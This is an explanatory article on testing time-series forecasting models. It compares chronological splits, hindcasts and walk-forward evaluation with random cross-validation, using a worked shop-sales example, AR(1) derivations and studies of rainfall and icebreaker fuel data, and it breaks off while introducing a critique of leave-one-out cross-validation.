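# Chronological train-test splits and hindcasts for time-series forecasters, compared with random cross-validation

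## What a forecast test has to measure

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a river's level each hour, a country's output each quarter, or a shop's sales each day. Time-series forecasting means predicting later values of the series from earlier ones, sometimes using other data such as the weather or the calendar. Because people use forecasts for the future, they normally test a forecasting model on data that come after the data they fitted it on. To do this, they use a chronological split, which divides the series at one or more dates so that every test value is later than every training value.

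The usual practice in most of machine learning is a random split, which assigns data points to training and test sets by chance, or K-fold cross-validation, which cuts the data into K parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other K − 1. On a time series, these methods can give quite different error figures from a chronological split for the same model, because the two approaches measure different things.

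### A shop and its sales

Suppose a shop has recorded how many items it sold on each of the 546 days from Monday 1 January 2024 to Sunday 29 June 2025. Let $y_t$ be the sales on day $t$. On that last Sunday evening, the owner orders stock for the coming week and wants a forecast for each of the next seven days. The forecast origin, $T$, is the last time point whose data the forecaster may use, here day 546. The lead time, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the value forecast, so Monday has a lead time of 1 and the following Sunday a lead time of 7. The horizon is the longest lead time, here 7. The symbol $\hat y_{T+h|T}$ stands for the forecast of sales on day $T+h$ from data up to day $T$.

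Sales on nearby days resemble one another. A hot spell lifts several days in a row, and Saturdays look like other Saturdays. The name for this is autocorrelation: correlation between values of one series at different times. At a lag of $k$ days the usual estimate is

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of the whole series. For the shop, $r_1$ and $r_7$ would both be well above zero. Without some autocorrelation the past sales would be no help in forecasting the future ones.

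A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* gives the everyday definition, which requires the mean, variance and autocorrelation to stay constant. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a stricter one, in which the joint probability distribution of the values in a window of any length must stay the same as the window slides along the series. Drift is any departure from this, including trends, seasonal cycles, changes in variance and structural breaks, which are sudden changes such as a jump to a new level. By this definition, the shop's series drifts even in a quiet year because of its Saturdays. This weekly cycle does little harm, since the record holds 78 complete weeks of it. A rival shop opening across the road does much more harm, because nothing in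 the earlier data resembles it.

The simplest forecast is the naive forecast, which predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed, $\hat y_{T+h|T}=y_T$. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus fresh noise, $y_{t+1}=y_t+\varepsilon_t$, because the past holds no information about the noise. When Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series, the naive forecast had a typical error of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest.

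Real data can behave in nearly the same way. The same researchers tested a naive forecast on a dataset of daily exchange rates. The paper introducing Autoformer, a large neural network for long-range forecasting, had reported good results on this dataset without comparing them with a naive forecast. The naive forecast beat Autoformer at every horizon the researchers tried. At 96 days, its mean squared error was 0.078, compared with 0.149 for Autoformer when they reran it.

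### Error measures

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_{T+h}=y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h|T}$. Some people who forecast demand for a living reverse the sign: in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, a forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 counts as an error of +2, so that positive numbers mean too much stock. The sign makes no difference to the three common summaries of $n$ errors, the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and the root mean squared error:

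$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i| \qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2 \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The table shows how the shop's week might turn out, using invented figures. It compares the naive forecast with a seasonal version, which repeats the sales from the same weekday one week earlier.

| Day | Items sold | Naive forecast | Error | Same day last week | Error |
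|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 92 | 100 | −8 | 90 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 95 | 100 | −5 | 97 | −2 |
| Wednesday | 98 | 100 | −2 | 96 | 2 |
| Thursday | 104 | 100 | 4 | 108 | −4 |
| Friday | 120 | 100 | 20 | 117 | 3 |
| Saturday | 141 | 100 | 41 | 136 | 5 |
| Sunday | 106 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 6 |

The naive forecast has an MAE of 12.3 items, an MSE of 318 and an RMSE of 17.8. The seasonal version has an MAE of 3.4, an MSE of 14 and an RMSE of 3.7. Squaring gives big misses more weight. Saturday accounts for just under half of the naive forecast's total absolute error but three quarters of its total squared error. An owner who can tolerate small misses but loses customers when the shelves are empty on a Saturday would prefer a squared measure.

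The choice of error measure also affects which forecast ranks best. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and their median minimises the expected absolute error, so when sales have a long upper tail, a forecaster can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other. All three measures depend on scale, so an MAE of 12 would be poor for this shop and excellent for a supermarket.

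### The expected error after the origin

On Sunday evening the owner would like to know how large next week's errors will be. That is impossible, since next week's sales do not exist yet. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, start from the same difficulty and fall back on a different question: how large is the error on average? They write this for a forecast one step ahead. For a general lead time it becomes

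$$\mathrm{Err}_h(T)=E\big[L(y_{T+h},\,\hat y_{T+h|T})\big]$$

where $L$ is the squared or absolute error and $E$ is an average over the ways in which things could turn out. In words, the target is the expected error, at lead time $h$, of a model fitted on data up to $T$ and used after $T$.

The lead time has to be part of the definition because errors normally grow with it. On a random walk whose daily noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the naive forecast for $h$ days ahead is the sum of $h$ independent noise terms, so its expected squared error is $h\sigma^2$. A forecast for seven days ahead therefore has seven times the expected squared error of a forecast for tomorrow. A single error figure with no lead time attached is of little use for judging either forecast.

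A model fitted on data up to $T$ has parameters estimated from a finite record, so they are a little off. Clark and McCracken distinguish the accuracy a model would have with its true parameter values from the accuracy it has with estimated ones. The shop owner, with 546 days of data, has only estimated values. An elaborate model can therefore describe the sales better than a simple one and still forecast them worse.

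Clark and McCracken's version of the expected error is unconditional, meaning it averages over all the circumstances in which the owner might be forecasting. A conditional version is the expected error given what the owner knows on this particular Sunday, for instance that June was unusually hot. The owner arguably wants the conditional version, but it is harder to estimate because a single history contains few Sundays like this one.

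Two other quantities are easy to compute and easy to confuse with the target. One is the in-sample error, the average error on the days the owner used to fit the model. A model with a free parameter for every day would reproduce all 546 values exactly, so its in-sample error would be zero, but it would be useless for forecasting Monday.

In-sample fit can mislead even without overfitting. In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, a review of economic forecasting, Stock and Watson (2003) point out that a full-sample fit measures how useful a predictor would have been to someone who already had the full-sample coefficients, which no forecaster had if the coefficients change over time. Their analysis covered quarterly data from seven developed economies between 1959 and 1999, with up to 43 variables per country, most of them asset prices. The standard in-sample check, the Granger causality test,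 is whether a predictor improves the fit of a model that already includes the series' own past values. They found that a significant result gave little or no information about whether the predictor had been reliable.

Their review also gives a clear example of this gap. Three studies from the late 1990s fitted models to US data that included the 1990 recession, and found that the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates would have given advance warning of it. The forecasts economists published in 1989 using interest rates were more mixed. One predicted an imminent recession. In another, Campbell Harvey expected "a slowing of economic growth, but not zero or negative growth" through the third quarter of 1990. The recession began after the US economy peaked in July 1990.

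The error on a random held-out point can also be mistaken for forecast error. Suppose a random split puts Wednesday 14 May 2025 in the test set. The training set then probably contains the Tuesday before and the Thursday after, and a model can get close to the right answer by choosing a value between them. Its error on that Wednesday is a gap-filling error, which is the right thing to measure if the till broke down that day and the owner wants to reconstruct the missing figure. But a forecast made on Sunday evening can't use later data, so the gap-filling error is usually lower than the forecast error. For one-step forecasts of a random walk, the mean squared error from gap-filling is half that from forecasting.

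### Why the later block is the default

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing a method in the situations in which people will use it. For a forecaster, this mostly means training on earlier data and testing on later data. The owner could set aside the last four weeks, fit the model on the 518 days up to Sunday 1 June 2025, forecast those four weeks, and compare the forecasts with actual sales. The model would then have data only from before the test days, just as it will have data only from before the days it forecasts after 29 June.

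Testing on a later block also makes the score reflect drift. If the rival shop opened on 9 June, the training data contain no trace of it, so the forecasts for the rest of June are too high and the error rises. A random split would put days after 9 June in both sets, so the model would train on examples of the new sales level, which the owner did not have on 1 June. Stock and Watson count the ability to detect changes towards the end of the sample among the main advantages of this kind of test.

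In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, several machine-learning models were fitted to a steadily rising series without any adjustment for the rise. The models could hardly predict values outside the range of their training data, and their forecasts were considerably worse in the second part of the test block than in the first. A shuffled test set would have contained few values outside that range, so it would have shown little sign of the fault.

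The later block still gives only an estimate of the target, and sometimes a poor one. From a single origin the owner gets exactly one error at a lead time of seven days. The common remedy is to let the origin move forward through the test block, a procedure with its own rules. In Clark and McCracken's notation, the first $R$ of the $T$ observations are for fitting, the remaining $P=T-R$ are for testing, and the estimate for one step ahead under squared error is

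$$\frac1P\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}\left(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1|t}\right)^2$$

For the shop, $R$ is 518 and $P$ is 28. At a lead time of seven days, there are only 22 forecasts to average, because the last six origins have no outcome yet.

All 22 errors come from the same June. If it rained for most of the month, the rain affected most of them, and they amount to far fewer than 22 independent pieces of evidence. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model beat a more appropriate one on a single held-out stretch. Stock and Watson found that forecasts from individual economic indicators were usually unstable, and that doing well in one period did not guarantee doing well later. No test on the shop's records can detect drift that begins after 29 June. The case for the later block is therefore modest. It gives a noisy estimate of the right quantity,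 while the in-sample and gap-filling errors measure something else.

### Hindcast, backtest and other names

A forecast made now for a past date, using only what was available at that date, has different names in different fields. Climate scientists call it a hindcast or retrospective forecast. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines these as using only information from before the forecast begins, and adds that a sequence of them can be used to calibrate a forecast system or measure its average skill. People in finance call it a backtest, whether they are testing trading strategies or the risk models that regulators make large banks check against past losses.

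Economists prefer the term "pseudo-out-of-sample forecast." "Out-of-sample" means that the test values were not used to fit the model, and "pseudo" means that the researcher already knows the outcomes. In Stock and Watson's example, an economist estimates a model on data through the last quarter of 1989, forecasts the first quarter of 1990 as if it were still the end of 1989, then moves forward a quarter and repeats the process. According to Hansen and Timmermann (2015), forecast comparisons are perhaps most often used today to compare models re-estimated in this way.

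Weather centres call hindcasts reforecasts. *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re‑forecasts proves beneficial*, by Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, describes the practice at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts as of 2019. Every Monday and Thursday, the centre used its current model to start sets of eleven forecasts covering the past 20 years. It used them to work out the model's typical weather at each lead time and to measure the model's skill.

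Each reforecast starts from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a modern model. This departs slightly from the rule that a forecast may use only information available at the time, since a forecaster on the day had no such reconstruction. The choice of reanalysis also affects the score. When Vitart and colleagues replaced an older reanalysis with a newer one and kept the same forecasting model, skill improved significantly for most variables, up to three weeks ahead outside the tropics and four weeks ahead within them.

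Oceanographers and engineers also use "hindcast" for a model run that isn't a forecast test. The Met Office's *Glossary of data terms* defines a hindcast as a model run over a historical period without feeding in observations of the thing being modelled. Observations can still enter indirectly, through the data that drive the model. For example, NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, produced a 30-year wave hindcast to describe the wave climate, driving a wave model with hourly winds from a reanalysis of the same 30 years. *Wind forcing calibration and wave hindcast comparison* (Stopa, 2018) notes that such datasets are regularly used in offshore and coastal engineering.

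A wave hindcast for a given Thursday uses the winds that actually blew that day, whereas a forecaster on Monday would have had only a forecast of them. Similarly, if a shop's sales model takes temperature as an input, the owner can run it over last June with the recorded temperatures to see how well it turns weather into sales. The error from that test leaves out the error in the weather forecast the owner would rely on when predicting sales on a Sunday evening.

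## Why a shuffled split usually gives too low an error

Suppose the shop owner ignores the calendar and randomly assigns 80% of the 546 days to training and 20% to testing. Unless a test day is the first or last of the record, the day before it and the day after it each have a 0.8 probability of being in the training set. Both are in the training set about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and neither is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Out of roughly 109 test days, about 70 have a training day on each side and four or five have none next to them.

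In the Sunday-evening forecast, by contrast, no day in the coming week has a training day after it, and only Monday has one directly before it. How much easier the shuffled test is depends on how closely each day resembles the next. For the simplest model of such a series, we can calculate the difference exactly.

### Forecasting and gap-filling on the same series

Let $y_t$ be the deviation of day $t$'s sales from their long-run average, and suppose that

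$$y_t=\phi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Each day's deviation is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous day's deviation plus noise $\varepsilon_t$, which has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from day to day. This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Its autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ days is $\phi^k$. The days are unrelated when $\phi=0$, and the process is the random walk when $\phi=1$.

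Take the forecast first. Applying the equation $h$ times from the origin $T$ gives

$$y_{T+h}=\phi^h y_T+\varepsilon_{T+h}+\phi\varepsilon_{T+h-1}+\dots+\phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}$$

At time $T$ nobody knows any of the noise terms, so the best forecast is $\phi^h y_T$ and the noise terms make up the error. They are independent, so their variances add:

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}$$

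At $\phi=0.9$, the forecast error variance is $\sigma^2$ one step ahead and $4.62\sigma^2$ ten steps ahead. At long lead times it levels off at $5.26\sigma^2$, the variance of the series, because by then the best forecast is the long-run average.

Now suppose $y_t$ is missing and both its neighbours are known. That gives two separate estimates of it. The day before gives $\phi y_{t-1}$, whose error is $\varepsilon_t$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The day after gives $y_{t+1}/\phi$, because $y_{t+1}=\phi y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$, and the error of that estimate has variance $\sigma^2/\phi^2$. The two errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and the inverse variances add up to $(1+\phi^2)/\sigma^2$. So the best estimate and its error variance are

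$$\hat y_t=\frac{\phi}{1+\phi^2}\,(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}),\qquad \text{error variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\phi^2}$$

At $\phi=0.9$ the error variance is $0.55\sigma^2$, and the estimate is nearly the plain average of the two neighbours. Knowing the rest of the series wouldn't reduce the error. Kolmogorov's formula, restated in *Some extensions of linear approximation and prediction problems for stationary processes* (2016), gives the smallest possible error for filling a gap in a stationary series when every other value is known. For an AR(1) series, it also comes to $\sigma^2/(1+\phi^2)$.

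A random split doesn't always leave both neighbours in place. Allévius (2018), in *On the precision matrix of an irregularly sampled AR(1) process*, derived the error variance when the nearest known values are $a$ steps before and $b$ steps after the missing one:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\phi^{2a})(1-\phi^{2b})}{(1-\phi^2)(1-\phi^{2(a+b)})}$$

Averaging this over the gaps that an 80/20 random split produces gives $0.64\sigma^2$ at $\phi=0.9$. The match with the 64% above is a coincidence. For a random walk the formula reduces to $\sigma^2ab/(a+b)$, which is $\sigma^2/2$ when both neighbours are known. The table gives error variances in units of $\sigma^2$.

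| $\phi$ | Both neighbours known | Average over an 80/20 random split | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 1 (random walk) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Knowing the next value as well as the previous one can at most halve the error variance, since $1+\phi^2$ is never more than 2. Most of the difference in the last column arises because a shuffled test point is almost always one step from known data, while the target of a ten-day forecast is ten steps away. So shuffling can understate the squared error of a one-day forecast by at most a factor of two, at least on this kind of series, but it can understate the error by much more at longer lead times.

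Gap-filling is still legitimate. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (2026) uses the two-sided method to fill in missing weeks of prices from mandis, India's agricultural markets. When a market has a usable price on only one side of a gap, the paper uses the forecasting formula above for the error variance.

Frequent sampling makes the problem worse. The following example uses $R^2$, the share of the variance in the test values that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, always predicting the average of the test values scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose a river's daily level follows an AR(1) with $\phi=0.9$. Gap-filling with both neighbours known has an $R^2$ of 0.895, and a ten-day forecast has an $R^2$ of 0.12. If someone logs the level every hour instead, the hourly $\phi$ is 0.996 and the $R^2$ of gap-filling rises to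 0.996. The ten-day forecast still has an $R^2$ of 0.12, because logging more often doesn't make the river more predictable.

### Which models gain from the neighbours

The calculation gives the lowest possible error when the neighbouring observations are available. How close a particular model gets to it depends on whether it can identify those observations.

A nearest-neighbour model whose only input is the day number can predict each value by averaging the two training days closest in time. When both adjacent days are in the training set, its error variance at $\phi=0.9$ is $0.55\sigma^2$, which matches the theoretical minimum to two decimal places. After the end of the record, it can only average the last two training days, whatever the lead time. A shuffled test would rate this model as close to perfect, although its error variance ten days ahead is $6.78\sigma^2$, worse than the $5.26\sigma^2$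 from always predicting the long-run average.

A decision tree, which predicts by sorting rows into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, behaves similarly. With the day number as an input, it can cut the record into short intervals and predict the average of each. Random forests and gradient boosting (XGBoost is a popular version) combine many trees and can do the same. A large enough neural network can fit a curve that passes through the training points. Any slowly changing input, such as the sea temperature or the weight of cargo on a ship, can stand in for the day number, because two rows that agree on all the slow inputs probably come from nearly the same moment.

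A linear model on a few past values can do very little of this. It has perhaps five coefficients, and adding the row for Thursday 15 May to the training set changes them only slightly. No setting of those coefficients can fit Wednesday 14 May in particular at the expense of other days.

An exercise in Stanford MS&E 125's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* predicts each day's air quality index in Los Angeles from the previous day's value, two recent averages and the day of the year. The model has an $R^2$ of 0.664 on a random split and 0.686 when trained on 2021–2022 and tested on 2023. The course's claim that the previous day's value lets the model "cheat" under a random split seems wrong for this model, because a real forecaster would also have that value. The mean absolute error did rise slightly, from 15.4 on the random split to 16.4 on 2023. But a naive forecast that repeats the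 previous day's value had an error of 16.1 on 2023, so the main problem with the random split was that it made the model look useful when it couldn't beat the naive forecast.

*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model on predicting whether the next day would be wet, using daily records from 35 rainfall stations in Bangladesh. One set of inputs contained only the station and the date, and the other added information about recent rainfall. The random split put 80% of the station-days in training, while the chronological split trained on 1948–1999 and tested on 2005–2014. The scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen wet day above a randomly chosen dry one, so guessing would score 0.5.

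| Model | Station and date only, random split | Station and date only, later years | With recent rainfall, random split | With recent rainfall, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.865 | 0.870 |
| Decision tree | 0.870 | 0.817 | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| Random forest | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.879 |
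| Gradient boosting | 0.866 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| Neural network | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The random forest given only the station and date had the highest score in the table on a random split. On later years, it did worse than the long-run average for each station and time of year, which scored 0.859. When recent rainfall is an input, the two splits give every model nearly the same score.

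Here, a test record's neighbours are mostly records from other stations on the same day. Rain tends to fall on many stations at once, and a random split leaves about 80% of the other stations' records for the test day in the training set. A tree that can isolate a single date can therefore base its prediction on whether it rained elsewhere that day. To check this, the researchers gave gradient boosting the average rainfall at the other stations on the day it was predicting, and its score on later years rose from 0.849 to 0.921. The nearest-neighbour model gained nothing in AUC from the random split, probably because averaging 50 neighbours from a random subsample of 100,000 rows dilutes the information from any single day.

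*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a much larger study, gives a cleaner ranking of models by how much they gain from leakage. In one experiment, Roth copied some of the test rows into the training data and measured each kind of model's average gain in AUC, divided by the standard deviation of the gains, across up to 2,047 datasets. With 10% duplication, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest neighbours and 1.11 for a single unrestricted decision tree. These were exact copies in mostly non-temporal data, so the figures don't carry over directly to time series, but a reading taken one second before a test reading is close to an exact copy.

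### Predicting a ship's fuel use

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) uses data of that kind. Instruments on a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*, logged its fuel flow and sailing conditions once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. After the researchers removed manoeuvring, unsteady running and outliers, about 3.88 million records of steady cruising remained.

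The models estimate the fuel flow at a given second from the ship's speed, the wind, the waves, and how deep and how level the hull sits in the water at that second. The researchers deliberately left out past fuel readings because they wanted a tool for planning voyages, and a voyage has no readings before the ship sails. So neighbouring seconds in the training set can only help the models through the slowly changing inputs.

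With an 80/20 random split of an unbroken recording, almost every test second has a training record close to it. The chance of having none within five seconds on either side is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million.

The researchers fitted six models with default settings twice, once on a random 80/20 split and once with the earliest 80% of the records for training and the latest 20% for testing. The table gives $R^2$ and the share of predictions within 15% of the true fuel flow.

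| Model | $R^2$, random | $R^2$, chronological | Within 15%, random | Within 15%, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 74% | 82% |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 0.84 | 74% | 82% |
| Lasso | 0.79 | 0.82 | 73% | 80% |
| Elastic net | 0.71 | 0.72 | 60% | 65% |
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 100% | 58% |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 99% | 59% |

The ranking of the models, which included ridge, lasso and elastic net (linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients), reversed between the random split and the later records. Anyone choosing a model by the random split would have picked the random forest, whose typical error was 17 litres an hour on that test and 188 on the later records. On those records it also did worse than a formula with three fitted coefficients, based on the cube of the ship's speed and the depth of its hull, which had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

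When the researchers repeated the random split ten times with different random seeds, the root mean squared error varied by less than 0.08 litres an hour for every model. Training and test scores, which are usually compared to check for overfitting, were also close for all six models under the random split. Neither check would have suggested that the error was too low. Eight of the eleven earlier studies of high-frequency ship data that Chittamuru and colleagues list used random splits alone. One of them reported an $R^2$ of 0.9977 for XGBoost from just over four days of one-second data.

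The $R^2$ of −0.36 probably overstates how badly random forests do this job, because it comes from default settings. After the researchers tuned the settings on time-ordered splits, the forest's $R^2$ on the later records was between 0.37 and 0.50, and XGBoost's ranged from about 0 to 0.69 depending on the tuning scheme. The linear ridge model still had a lower mean squared error in all 18 comparisons with the two tree-based models.

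Some of the trees' collapse also came from conditions changing between the two periods, which has little to do with neighbours. The training data covered several loading conditions, but the depth of the hull was 5.995 metres throughout the later records. Both tree-based models relied heavily on depth, which couldn't help them tell one later record from another. Trees also can't predict values beyond the range of their training data, whereas a linear model can.

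### Leakage, drift and training size

When a model scores better on a random split than on a chronological one, there are three possible causes:

1. Leakage. The training set holds neighbours of the test points, including later ones, that no forecaster would have.
2. Drift. A random split hides any change between the earlier and later periods, such as the opening of the rival shop.
3. Training size. In five-fold cross-validation every model trains on 80% of the data. Chronological tests often start from an early date and move forward, so their first models train on much less, and their errors are higher for that reason alone.

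The first two reasons are faults of the random split, since a real forecaster lacks the neighbouring days and faces drift. The third is a fault of the comparison, because the owner will forecast next week's sales with a model trained on all 546 days, and the error of a model trained on 100 of them is irrelevant.

One of Roth's experiments removes the third cause. It compares random five-fold cross-validation with walk-forward evaluation, which trains on data up to a certain date, tests on the data just after it, and then moves the date forward. Roth added a control that fills its training sets with rows in shuffled order, so that the control and the walk-forward test have equal training sizes at every step. Roth calls the difference between their AUC scores the pure temporal effect.

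Roth searched 1,853 public classification datasets for columns with time-related names and found them in 129. Of these, 92 contained currency exchange rates, which Roth used as a control group, reasoning that an efficient market leaves no pattern in time to exploit. Another 23 had columns that only sounded like dates, such as hours worked per week. The remaining 14 had real timestamps.

| Datasets | Number | Average pure temporal effect (AUC) | Share with a positive effect |
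|---|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Misleading column names | 23 | +0.002 | not given |

The effect was near zero in the control groups, as it should be if the method works. The result for the real timestamps is weaker than the average suggests. Eight of the 14 datasets (57%) had a positive effect, which is about what coin tosses would give. Four datasets, covering credit card fraud, an electricity market, a drug directory and road safety records, account for much of the average. For credit card fraud, the effect was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full 284,000. If the average uses the larger figure, replacing it with the smaller one would lower the average to about 0.015.

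Shuffling can matter more for time series than it did here, because most of these datasets are ordinary classification tables that include a date. Few of them resemble a river gauge or a ship's fuel meter, where consecutive rows are nearly the same. Roth similarly warns that real time-series work can show much larger inflation than this experiment could detect.

The control doesn't separate the first two causes, because a shuffled training set of the right size still contains neighbours of the test points as well as examples from the later period. Roth attributes the effect to drift. This is plausible for fraud, since criminals change their methods, but the design can't rule out leakage.

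The ship data let us roughly separate the effect of training on neighbouring seconds from the effect of training on later data. Besides the random and chronological splits, Chittamuru and colleagues cut the training records into five unbroken stretches and tested a model on each stretch after training it on the other four. This removes the neighbouring seconds but still lets the model train on later data. The table gives the root mean squared error in litres an hour. The random-split figures use default settings, and the other two columns use settings tuned on the unbroken stretches.

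| Model | Random split | Unbroken stretches | Later records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17 | 111 | 114 |
| XGBoost | 23 | 104 | 161 |
| Ridge | 77 | 98 | 65 |

Almost all of the increase in the random forest's error came when the neighbouring records were left out of training, and testing on later records added next to nothing. This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because each stretch holds some 600,000 records, and leaving out that many can remove whole sets of sailing conditions along with the adjacent seconds. XGBoost's error rose again on the later records, so drift probably contributed too.

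Ridge, by contrast, had a lower error on the later records than under the random split, most likely because the ship happened to be sailing in conditions that suited a linear model. A random split can therefore give too high an error when neighbouring records in the training set help a model little and the later period is easy to predict.

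## When cross-validation is acceptable for a time series

The random forest that looked nearly perfect on the icebreaker data could use slowly changing inputs to match each test second to its neighbours. A model whose only inputs are the last few values of the series has much less information for this kind of matching. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argue in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard K-fold cross-validation is valid for such models as long as their errors are uncorrelated.

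Cross-validation is attractive because it uses more of the data for testing. If the shop owner holds out the last four weeks, the error estimate comes from 28 of the 546 days. In ten-fold cross-validation, almost every day is used for testing once, and each model still trains on 90% of the data.

### The series as a table of lagged values

An autoregressive model predicts each value from the $p$ values before it, which are its lags. To fit one with $p=7$, the owner turns the series into a table with one row per day. The row for Wednesday 14 May 2025 has the sales from 7 to 13 May as inputs and the sales on 14 May as the target. The first seven days have no full set of lags, so 546 days give 539 rows:

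$$\left[\begin{array}{cccc|c} y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_7 & y_8\\ y_2 & y_3 & \cdots & y_8 & y_9\\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots & \vdots\\ y_{539} & y_{540} & \cdots & y_{545} & y_{546}\end{array}\right]$$

K-fold cross-validation shuffles the rows, but each row keeps its own lags in order. A model tested on the row for 14 May gets the sales of the previous seven days as inputs, which a forecaster would also have had the evening before. It can't average the sales of 13 May and 15 May, as a gap-filling model would.

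The training rows do still overlap with the test row. The sales on 14 May are an input in the rows for the next seven days, and most of those rows will be in the training set. To see when this matters, write the series as

$$y_t=g(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})+\varepsilon_t$$

where $g$ is the best possible rule for using the lags and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise they can't predict. A model fitted on the training rows produces an approximation, $\hat g$, which has absorbed a little of the noise in each of those rows. If the noise on 15 May tends to resemble the noise on 14 May, a rule that bends towards 15 May also lands closer to 14 May than it deserves to, and the test error comes out too low. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, the bending gives no such help. The row for 14 May is then about as hard to predict as a row from next week.

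The errors are uncorrelated when the model includes all the lags that the series depends on. Bergmeir and colleagues describe this as nesting, meaning that the fitted model contains a more appropriate model as a special case. Suppose sales depend on sales one day and seven days earlier. A model with 14 lags contains the right model, because the other 12 coefficients can be zero. It may overfit, but cross-validation will show that. A model with only one lag doesn't contain the right model. If it predicts too few sales on one Saturday, it will probably do so on the next, so its errors are correlated at a lag of seven days.

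Bergmeir and colleagues supported the argument by simulating 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. When the model was correctly specified, K-fold cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a test on a single final block.

Several common situations fall outside the argument:

- The series has to be stationary. If the rival shop opens in June, no choice of lags will make a May row stand in for a July one.
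- The model has to treat each row separately. Exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks run through the series in order and carry an internal state forward, so they can't cope with randomly missing rows.
- The inputs have to be past values of the series. The temperature, the day number or the depth of a ship's hull can bring the neighbours back in.

The condition that errors are uncorrelated holds for one-step forecasts but usually fails for direct forecasts further ahead, even if the model is perfect. The error of a seven-day-ahead forecast includes noise from all seven days, and the error of the forecast made a day later includes noise from six of the same days.

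### Checking the errors for autocorrelation

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking the condition with a Ljung-Box test on the out-of-sample errors. The owner collects the error for each row from the fold in which that row was in the test set, puts the errors back in date order and calculates their autocorrelations $r_1,\dots,r_m$. The test combines them into one number:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

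where $n$ is the number of errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, $Q$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, or slightly fewer after the usual correction for fitted coefficients. Its average is then about $m$, and a much larger value is evidence of autocorrelation.

Suppose the errors of the model with one lag, which has 545 rows, have an autocorrelation of 0.19 at a lag of seven days and zero at every other lag. Then $Q$ is 20.0. With $m=7$ the 5% threshold is 14.1, so the model fails. With $m=14$ the threshold is 23.7 and the model passes, because the seven extra lags raise the threshold and add nothing to $Q$. It is safer to look at the individual autocorrelations as well. For 545 uncorrelated errors, each autocorrelation should lie within about 0.084 of zero 95% of the time, and 0.19 is far outside that range.

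A model that fails the test has left predictable structure in its errors, and cross-validation will tend to understate its true error. The remedy is to add lags, which would be worth doing anyway because the model is missing information it could use. Passing is weaker evidence because the test only detects linear correlation and can easily miss a moderate one on a short series.

### The cross term

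In *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), Amaze Lusompa, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, objects that uncorrelated errors are not enough to make cross-validation acceptable. Lusompa works with leave-one-out cross-validation, which is K-fold with one row in each fold.

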